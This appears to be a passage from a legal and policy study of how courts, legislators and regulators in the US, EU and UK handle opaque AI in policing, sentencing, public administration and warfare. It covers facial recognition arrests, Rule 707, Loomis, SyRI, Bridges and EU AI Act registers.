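| Further evidence | Innocent matches it would fit | Culprits it would fit | Chance that a person it fits is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Phone records place the person near the crime, which is true of the culprit and 1% of innocent people | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
| A witness picks the person's photograph, as she would for 90% of culprits and 80% of innocent lookalikes | 8 | 0.9 | 10% |

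The percentages are invented, but the difference between the last two rows is real. A phone's location doesn't depend on its owner's face, whereas a witness who picks a lookalike may only be repeating the program's mistake, as Robert Dillon's lawyers argue. An explanation of which facial features produced the match would not reveal this. The defence needs to know the error rate, the size of the database and how the police found their other evidence.

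### When a match can justify an arrest

American police need probable cause for an arrest, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, the Kentucky cheque fraud case, a federal judge held in November 2026 that an uncorroborated AI conclusion does not meet this standard. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established when they acted. According to ID Tech, he argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation.

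Few courts had ruled on facial recognition arrests by 2024, when police arrested Osorio, so the argument for immunity had some basis. But the requirement of probable cause long predates the software. The judge refused to grant immunity at this stage, and Kilmer can raise it again once both sides have gathered evidence. Osorio also points out in the complaint that the detective's own department allowed facial recognition only as a source of leads. Kentucky League of Cities (2025) publishes a police policy with a similar limit for both arrests and search warrants. Breaking such a policy does not in itself violate the Constitution, but it makes it harder for an officer to claim he was not warned.

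The ruling requires corroboration, but not an explanation or an error rate. This requirement may eventually prove too rigid. A DNA match can be enough for an arrest. If police could show that a face search was as reliable, even with a huge database and a poor image, it would be odd to treat the two differently. Police rarely have the figures to show this, so requiring corroboration is sensible for now.

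Corroboration protects suspects only if courts are strict about what counts. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after software picked her out and the victim then chose her photograph from a set. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her claim against the officer, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Dillon may face the same difficulty. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that, according to police, two witnesses picked his photograph from a group of similar ones. The second identification adds little if both witnesses just chose the closest lookalike.

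In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's software matched him to a banned customer. According to his complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer later testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that "there was none". On that account, the officer knew the right standard but made the arrest without meeting it.

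### What police must tell the judge

A judge considering a warrant usually hears only from the police, so the decision depends on their candour. In a Cleveland murder case, police obtained a search warrant without disclosing that Clearview AI's facial recognition software had led them to the suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert. Clearview states that its results are inadmissible in court. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that Judge Richard McMonagle excluded the evidence. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause on its own.

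A face match can usefully be compared to an informant's tip, because American courts have long experience of assessing informants. They consider how the informant knows, how often the informant has been right before and whether the police have confirmed the tip. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. The equivalents for a face match are an explanation, an error rate and corroboration, and a judge could weigh them in the same way if the police supplied the information.

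In September 2025 an appeal court reversed McMonagle's decision, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, because he had not decided whether the police made false statements deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of their application would have justified the search. The court sent the case back for those findings.

This test is hard for a defendant to meet, because he has to find out that the police used the software, prove more than carelessness and then show that an honest application would have failed. The ACLU complaint in Dillon's civil case similarly contends that no reasonable magistrate would have approved the warrant after reading everything the officer left out. A simpler rule would require police to disclose every face search in a warrant application, along with the image, the number of candidates and the evidence against a match. New Jersey legislators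 are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports.

### Police reports written by AI

Courts also judge probable cause from officers' written reports, and AI now drafts some of these. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that turns their audio into a report. Its chief executive has said this could save a quarter of an officer's time. Techdirt, a technology news site, is sceptical and cites a program in Heber City, Utah, that reported that an officer had turned into a frog. That mistake is obvious, but an invented remark by a suspect would be much harder to spot.

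California has regulated police reports written with AI since January 2026, under Senate Bill 524. If AI wrote any part of a report, the report must disclose this and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on.

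The first draft matters because it shows which statements in a report came from the program and which from the officer. Suppose the final version states that a suspect reached for his waistband, but nothing on the recording supports this. If the sentence is in the first draft, the program generated it and the officer approved it. If not, the officer added it, perhaps from memory. A defence lawyer would question the officer differently in each case, but without the draft she could not tell which had happened.

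In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Axon's Draft One for not keeping its original drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Storing them would create extra work, but most of that work would be giving defendants evidence they could use. Nobody keeps the sentences an officer deletes from an ordinary report either, but the officer wrote them and can answer questions about them in court, which the program cannot do.

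A recent Arizona case shows why labelling a police report as AI-assisted is not enough. A state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera in October 2026 on suspicion of drink-driving, after he had allegedly driven at over 100 mph. Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that the trooper's statement ended with a notice that Truleo, an AI program, had helped to generate it and that all the facts came from the officer. Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner, wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations. He could not find probable cause, so he released Quidera, who then missed his trial date.

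The notice gave Fenzel a reason to doubt the report but no way to resolve that doubt. A first draft and the trooper's original notes or dictation might have resolved it in minutes. Fenzel's decision also gives police an incentive to leave out such notices where no law requires them. California's combination of a label and a draft is therefore better than a label alone. It makes reports traceable, but it does not explain why the program produced particular wording or require police to publish how often its output contains made-up information.

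### State v. Arteaga

After an arrest, the defence can ask for more information. *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal case, concerned Francisco Arteaga, whom prosecutors accused of robbing a shop in 2019. New Jersey analysts had found no match for the robber's face. The New York Police Department then ran its own search and reported Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses picked him from sets of photographs.

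Arteaga's lawyers sought 13 kinds of information, which a trial judge had refused. They included the following:

| Information sought | What the defence could use it to test |
|---|---|
| The name and version of the software, and its error rates | How often it is wrong, and in what conditions |
| The original image and any edited copies | Whether an analyst's changes affected the result |
| The full list of candidates, with their scores or ranks | Whether someone else was nearly as good a match |
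| The size and contents of the database | How many innocent lookalikes the search could be expected to find |
| The analyst's report, training and qualifications | How a list of candidates became one possible match |
| The facial measurements used and the source code | How the program compares faces |

The appeal court reversed the trial judge and ordered disclosure. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must give the defence important evidence that could help it. The court reasoned that the reliability of the search was relevant to whether the witnesses were right, whether the police had investigated properly and whether somebody else had committed the robbery. This was so even though the prosecution would rely on the witnesses instead of the software, because the software had determined whose photograph they saw.

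Most of the items listed concern the error rate and the particular search. Only the last row comes close to explaining the score, and it is probably the least useful. The candidate list could include another suspect, and anyone can understand it. A public notice that the police use facial recognition would not give the defendant any of this information.

The ruling binds only New Jersey courts and helps only defendants who know that a search took place. Most American prosecutions also end in guilty pleas, often before the defence has seen much of the evidence. A defendant in jail may accept a short sentence rather than wait months for a dispute about software to be resolved, so early disclosure helps him much more than disclosure just before a trial.

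### Trade secrets

Companies that make forensic software often refuse to disclose how it works, arguing that competitors would copy it. Most of the leading disputes concern programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. These programs are statistical and not always AI in the modern sense, but they raise the same legal question.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), the evidence against a man charged with a 1977 murder included a result from TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. A California appeal court held that the program's maker did not have to disclose the source code, because the defence had not shown that it needed the code to test the result.

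Rebecca Wexler, an American law professor, criticised this approach in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She described *Chubbs* as probably the first American case to recognise a trade-secret privilege in a criminal trial. A privilege lets its holder withhold relevant evidence unless the other side meets a higher standard of need. The defence may therefore have to prove that a program contains an important fault before it can look for one.

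Wexler argues that protective orders are enough to protect companies' secrets in criminal cases. Courts in commercial disputes often order one business to disclose secrets to another under a protective order, which forbids the recipient to use them for anything except the case. A defendant accused of murder is much less likely than a rival company to use the secrets to develop competing DNA software. Wexler also argues that a special privilege to withhold them would encourage companies to exaggerate their claims of secrecy, and would treat their property as more important than other sensitive information that courts already handle.

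Vendors give three main replies. The first is that protective orders can fail, and a leak is hard to trace and impossible to reverse. The risk is real, but courts accept it when only money is at stake, so it is a weak reason to refuse disclosure to someone who could go to prison.

Their second reply is that source code is nearly useless to the defence. TrueAllele's maker told a New Jersey court that its program had about 170,000 lines and that an expert reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. But experts do not look for faults by reading every line at that speed, and in *State v. Pickett* (2021) the court ordered disclosure under a protective order. Experts have found problems by examining code. In 2016 a federal judge in New York let the defence examine the code of the city medical examiner's own DNA program, and an expert discovered that it discarded some data in a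 way that its published description did not mention. The city continued to defend the program's results.

The third and best reply from vendors is that validation studies show whether a program works, as trials do for a drug, and that nobody needs to read the code to run one. This is often true of facial recognition, because the source code does not explain the scores. But the argument supports giving the defence access to the program. If testing is the right method, the defence should be able to run the software on its own photographs, including dark and angled ones, and publish any errors it finds. If a company refuses both to disclose the code and to allow independent testing, the court has to rely on the company's own claims.

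### Proposed Rule 707

In an American federal trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert witness to show that her opinion will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that she has reliably applied reliable methods. If she relies on AI, the court can examine the AI as part of her method.

The difficulty arises when nobody calls an expert, because a police employee could run a face recognition program and present the match without knowing how the program works. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, explains the proposed solution, Rule 707. It would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

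The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. Most commentators thought its term "machine-generated" evidence too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead yet, but revised the draft. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" instead and requires reasonable notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

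A draft note also lists what courts should consider:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions;
- what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output;
- whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it; and
- whether the other side has received enough information about how and why it works.

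The draft comes closer than any of the court rulings to deciding whether a court should require an explanation or accept a low error rate instead. Under the draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party relying on it has not proved that the system is reliable. The party may still prove reliability if an expert describes how the system was trained and if validation studies show a low error rate. This is roughly Alex London's argument about medicine, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque system. The draft does not require corroboration, which in a trial is mostly a matter for the jury.

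The proposal has influential opponents. The Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs, according to Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors are already presenting AI evidence without experts. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage this practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor whose suggestions influenced the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

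Roth's answer is persuasive. The Justice Department is right that Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but a party can avoid that rule by not calling an expert. For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty, according to the summary of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, another law professor, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

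Bellin wants to fill the gap by treating statements by AI as hearsay. Witnesses cannot repeat in court what another person told them unless an exception applies, and he would extend this rule to a machine's statements. One advantage is that courts already know the hearsay rules well. The committee had doubted that hearsay fits, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the absent speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's proposal could still keep out the officer's remark about ChatGPT. For a face match from tested software, though, the court would need to know the error rate, which Rule 707 addresses more directly.

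Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee planned to consult technical experts in autumn 2026, and the revised draft would need a new round of public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Even if adopted, the rule would govern only evidence at federal trials. State courts, which handle most criminal cases, have their own rules. Rule 707 also would not have applied to the warrant for Dillon's arrest, because federal evidence rules generally do not cover warrant applications.

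### State v. Loomis

Those rules do not generally cover sentencing either, and the leading American case on a secret algorithm concerns a sentence. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The algorithm, COMPAS, rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

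Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him, but its owner, Northpointe, refused to disclose this because it was a trade secret. He argued that the secrecy violated his constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not check the information's accuracy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that it was enough that he could check his criminal record and the answers entered into the program.

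That answer covers only mistakes in the input data. Loomis could correct a wrong conviction date, but he could not argue that COMPAS gave too much weight to his age.

The court instead required warnings. Reports containing COMPAS scores must tell judges that:

- the owner has kept the method secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies suggest that the program may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk; and
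- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

Judges learn from the last warning that the state does not know how accurate the score is for the people they are sentencing. A court could reasonably have concluded that judges should wait for the study. General warnings also did little to protect clinicians from wrong AI advice, and there is no obvious reason why judges would resist it better.

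*Loomis* requires something like corroboration. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. However, seeing "high risk" may make a judge find those other reasons more convincing. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The lawyers on both sides could not answer many of the court's questions, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

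### The EU's passenger-data ruling

The CJEU took a much stricter view of opaque systems in Case C-817/19 (2022). An EU directive requires airlines to give governments information about their passengers, such as travel dates and payment details. Government units check this information against police databases and "pre-determined" criteria for identifying people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the system.

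The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive that person of an effective legal remedy.

It is uncertain how far this goes. The first reason does not exclude a model that stays fixed after training, because such a model does not alter its own criteria. The second reason might exclude it if nobody can say why it flagged someone. An authority that used such a model would be taking a considerable legal risk.

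The ruling also requires that a passenger be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria at first. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. The CJEU noted that at least five out of six people the automated searches flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly identified. An official must therefore review every match individually, using objective standards, before the authorities act on it. This is weaker than corroboration in the American sense, because the official might find no new evidence, but at that error rate it would spare most of the people flagged from further action.

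### The Law Enforcement Directive

The passenger ruling interprets a single directive, whereas the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 is the general law on how European police use personal data to investigate crime. The 2016 directive applies instead of the GDPR and gives suspects less protection. Its Article 11 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least human intervention. If an officer reviews a face match before making an arrest, this ban will usually not apply.

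Article 14 gives people access to the data that police hold about them. It omits the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", from which the CJEU derived a right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet. Only the preamble mentions an explanation of a decision. States may restrict access, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, and may withhold the reasons for a refusal if giving them would defeat the purpose of the refusal.

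A person whose request is refused can ask the data protection authority to check the file. The authority may tell him only that it has made the necessary checks. In a 2023 ruling, the CJEU held that he must be able to challenge that outcome in court, but he would have to do so without knowing what the authority had found. This secrecy makes sense while police are still watching a suspect, but much less once they have charged him.

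The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may help in some cases, since Annex III includes many police systems, but EU and national law can restrict it. A defendant will usually do better under the 2012 directive on information in criminal proceedings, which gives the defence access to all material evidence in the authorities' possession, whether it helps or harms the prosecution, with narrow exceptions that a court can review. This evidence should include any facial recognition candidate list or edited photograph in the police file. The directive may not cover a vendor's test results if the police never obtained them, so a force that buys facial recognition software should contractually require the vendor to disclose the software's error rates and allow defence testing.

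## Public registers, impact assessments and notice

A defendant can at best obtain the evidence in their own case, but some faults are visible only across many cases. Suppose a police camera scans 100,000 faces in a year, 10,000 of them belonging to Black people, and wrongly flags 40 people, 20 of whom are Black. Each of the 40 experiences one mistake, which an officer may resolve with an apology. Only someone with the totals can see that the system wrongly flagged 1 in 500 Black people and 1 in 4,500 others.

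Lawmakers have tried to give outsiders a wider view through public registers, which list the AI systems that authorities use, and impact assessments, in which an organisation sets out a system's likely harm before using it. Journalists, legislators and campaigners can then ask questions that an individual suspect or patient would not know to ask, and so can a court if somebody brings a case.

### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

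Article 27 of the AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, applies to public bodies and to private bodies that provide public services. Before they first use a system listed in Annex III, they must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Banks and insurers must do the same if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty does not cover systems for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity.

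Before using its home care program, Helena's city would have to set out:

- how its caseworkers will use the score;
- for how long and how often they will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking account of the provider's instructions;
- how people will oversee the program; and
- what the city will do if harm occurs, including how residents can complain.

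In a careful assessment, the city would have checked where the family details came from and how old they were. It could then have decided to telephone applicants before refusing them, which would have saved Helena an appeal. But Article 27 does not expressly require the city to test its data, consult applicants or abandon the program if the risks are too great. The city must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, but does not need its approval. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead if its data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce.

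The hospital would not have to assess the software that read Helena's brain scan, because medical devices come under Annex I.

The Digital Omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the city may refer to its data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must also produce a template questionnaire with an automated tool for filling it in. This sensibly avoids duplication, but copied text about data security would not help the city decide whether it is fair to subtract 15 points because an applicant's daughter lives nearby.

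### The EU database

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires providers to register Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into service. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Private users do not have to, so a loan applicant could look up a credit-scoring program in the database but not which banks use it. Under Article 71, most entries must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a journalist could download and compare them.

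Annex VIII of the EU AI Act lists what each entry in the EU database of high-risk AI systems must contain. The provider describes the system's purpose, inputs and operating logic. A public authority that uses the system adds a summary of its fundamental-rights assessment. Article 27 does not require the authority to publish the full assessment, so residents may see only the summary.

Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Article 49 also omits the description of inputs and logic and the summary of the assessment from these entries. The market surveillance authority should still receive the assessment's results separately.

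Police have good reason to hide details of a current investigation, but that does not justify hiding from residents that their local force uses facial recognition. The Act could have let forces withhold particular details instead of closing the whole section. Article 77, which the Omnibus also amended, is a partial remedy. A national body that enforces fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can request documents from the market surveillance authority if it needs them for its work. That authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could therefore question a police force about an assessment that is not public.

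Registration also covers systems that would be high-risk if their providers had not judged them exempt. The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, but The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that negotiators had restored it. Under the final regulation, however, providers no longer have to summarise in the register why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they sell it. The public will see which exemption a provider relies on, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, but not why the provider thinks it applies. Providers must still document their reasons for regulators, so a short public summary would have taken little extra work.

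None of this is useful to the public yet. The Omnibus postponed Article 27 and the other core duties to December 2027, but not Article 49. The duty to register therefore "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission will not set up the database until the second half of 2027. Providers may therefore have to register in a database that does not exist, though they could argue, as deployers could about Article 86, that the duty has no practical effect until December 2027.

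### Telling people directly

A register helps only people who think to search it, so the AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty, too, starts in December 2027. Helena's city would have to tell her about the program even if she never asked, and she could then request an explanation under Article 86.

For law enforcement, the AI Act refers instead to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive. That article requires police to make general information available, such as who controls the data and why it is processed, but states can let them delay or withhold the further details they would otherwise give a particular person. A European suspect in Robert Dillon's position might therefore learn from a police website that the force uses facial recognition, but not that the force had used it on him.

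### British and American lists

The United Kingdom and the United States started publishing lists earlier. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. Each record has a short summary in plain language and a longer section on the data, the model, human oversight and risks. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, by policy rather than statute. By January 2025 the website held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Departments have since published more.

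In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. Agencies have stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They must test it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. If they cannot meet these requirements, they must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

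| | EU database | UK standard | US inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of Annex III systems, and public authorities that use them | Central departments and some other national bodies | Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies |
| Police | Entries in a non-public section | Forces may publish voluntarily | Federal police, but not state or local forces |
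| Size | Opening expected in the second half of 2027 | 33 records in January 2025 | More than 2,100 uses in 2024, up from about 700 in 2023 |

The 60-fold difference in size is a poor measure of openness. The American inventories include internal tools, such as programs that search documents, which the British standard mostly leaves out. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that 15 of the 20 inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate information.

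The larger gap is in policing. A federal inventory would not have listed the Jacksonville sheriff's facial recognition program, because the sheriff is a local official. The British standard does not require South Wales Police to publish a record of its cameras. People have had to rely on courts for systems like these.

### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It combined records from several public bodies about the residents of chosen neighbourhoods and marked some people as worth investigating. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including debts, housing, education and health insurance. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued.

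In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But a law that interferes with private life must strike a fair balance, and the judges could not tell whether this one did, because the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret. The government told the court that SyRI did not use deep learning but gave it no way to check. It also did not notify people that SyRI had analysed their data, which made it hard for them to defend themselves.

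The judgment removed the legal basis for SyRI, and the government did not appeal. The court objected that nobody outside the government could verify any important claim about the system, including the claim that it did not discriminate against people in the poor neighbourhoods where the government had used it. An interpretable model kept secret would have failed the same test. The court did not require the government to explain each result or publish every detail of the model.

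### Bridges v South Wales Police

Six months later, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on live facial recognition. South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The system automatically deleted the data of anyone who did not match. It scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The police had put up signs and announced their plans on social media, but Bridges said that in 2017 he had no warning until he was close to the police van.

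The Court of Appeal found three faults:

- The rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The interference with private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires.
- The force's data protection impact assessment wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe Article 8, so it had not properly assessed the risks.
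- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data because it was commercially confidential. The court understood why, but held that this did not excuse the police from doing their own checks. This approach to trade secrets is better than arguing over who may read the source code, because it keeps the buyer responsible for checking the software. A force that cannot get the information it needs can choose another supplier or test the software itself.

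Bridges did not win on every ground, because the court thought the benefits of the two deployments outweighed their very small effect on him. South Wales Police later rewrote its policies and resumed using live facial recognition. The judgment also led to better evidence about when the police can use the technology fairly. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, but significantly more false matches for Black people at lower settings.

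### UK facial recognition law in December 2026

Six years after *Bridges*, Britain still has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, police rely on common law powers combined with data protection, human rights and equality law. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complained that the technology had spread without specific legislation. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (December 2025) argued that existing law was adequate for current use, but that much wider use needed more specific rules. The *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), from the data protection regulator, supported police use if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent.

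On 4 November 2026 the government announced its plans. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), they include:

- a law allowing police to use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area;
- independent testing for bias by age, sex and race;
- binding codes of practice for the police and for private businesses such as shops; and
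- a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

These plans partly address the faults the court found in *Bridges*. The limit on location is loose, because wanted people could be in almost any city centre, and the announcement does not specify who may be on a watchlist. The watchdog would be a bigger change, because a regulator with the power to inspect forces could find the same faults without waiting for a claimant. At present, somebody like Bridges has to notice the camera, find lawyers and spend years in court.

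On 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards would be in the statute, who would judge whether a technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026).

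Police use of facial recognition is growing, and forces will probably have more vans and a new program for searching stored images before the watchdog exists. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales, and forces can start using the search program next year.

### Whether disclosure helps offenders

The Dutch government kept SyRI's model secret because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. This fear is reasonable for some details of a model. If a fraud program flagged households that used too little water for the number of people registered there, someone committing fraud who knew this could leave a tap running to avoid being flagged.

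But that cheat would gain nothing from learning how often the program is wrong, whether it flags women more often than men or who checks its results. These are the facts that a court or a newspaper most needs. Publishing some indicators a program may use, such as age or a past conviction, would also help cheats little, because people cannot easily change them. An authority that wants to keep an indicator secret should have to show how somebody could exploit it, and should still let an independent examiner see it.

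The Metropolitan Police announced a pilot of fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, before it began. The Home Office reports that the cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, so public knowledge of them did not make them useless, though the figures do not show how many wanted people stayed away. The police also reported a 10.5 per cent fall in local crime, but this may have had causes other than the cameras.

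### Whether registers and assessments become paperwork

Critics also object that officials will fill in the forms and carry on as before. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, assessed a program that chooses which claims for advance benefit payments to check for fraud, and found significant differences in how the program treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept using it, arguing that staff made the final decisions. The public learned of the results in December 2024 only because campaigners had made a freedom of information request.

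West Midlands Police led development of a program to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. Early tests suggested that it could be up to 75 per cent accurate, but the developers then found an error in how they had prepared the data. After they corrected it, accuracy for the West Midlands fell to between 14 and 19 per cent. The force's independent ethics committee, which publishes its papers, rejected the project, and the police stopped developing the program in that form, Wired magazine reported in 2020.

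Amsterdam also abandoned Smart Check, a program meant to select welfare applications for investigation. The city had chosen an interpretable model, tested it for bias and consulted a council representing benefit recipients, which opposed the project. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. Developers corrected this, but when the city tried the program on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at selecting cases. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with other news organisations, reported that the city then ended it.

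In both cases, testing was more useful than filling in forms, and it happened while the police and the city could still withdraw without much embarrassment. Someone outside the development team also saw the results. Article 27 doesn't guarantee testing or outside scrutiny. The AI Office could partly correct this by using its questionnaire to ask deployers what accuracy they measured on their own cases, how errors differed between groups and what result would make them stop using the system.

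Evidence that a register entry alone has stopped a deployment is much harder to find. Lawsuits ended both SyRI and a UK Home Office program that sorted visa applications partly by nationality. The Home Office withdrew its program in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing. In both cases, campaigners had to find out enough about a largely secret system to challenge it. A register could have saved them some of that work, but only if it covered the systems that authorities least want to discuss. The EU has put many of those in the non-public section of its register.

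## Responsibility and explanation in military AI

The EU's register has no entries for weapons, even in its closed section, because the AI Act does not apply to AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on purpose, so if an army lends its image-recognition program to the police, the Act applies to what the police do with it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI also excludes national defence.

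Helena can therefore ask her city why it refused her home care, but if an army bombs a man's house on a program's recommendation, he cannot use either text to ask why. Armies must instead follow the laws of war, which cover every weapon, with or without AI. Those laws impose strict duties on attackers but give the people they attack no right to be told why.

### The laws of war

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The United States never joined it, but accepts that many of its rules bind every state as custom. Under the protocol, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must:

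- aim only at combatants and military objectives;
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is one of these;
- hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage; and
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

International judges have assessed commanders by what a reasonably well-informed person in their position would have done with the information available at the time. That information includes an AI system's output and anything the commander knows about the system's faults. If testers have told a commander that a program mistakes one civilian building in ten for a barracks at night, she should probably send a drone to look before attacking a building that the program picked out after dark. If nobody told her, she has a better excuse, and the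 blame may lie with whoever kept the figure from her. The error rate affects what she must do, although it does not explain any single output.

Criminal guilt is harder to establish. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, to which the United States and Russia do not belong, a commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule, known as command responsibility, applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the commander committed the crime herself, usually by intending to attack civilians. A commander who honestly trusted a faulty program would rarely have had that intent.

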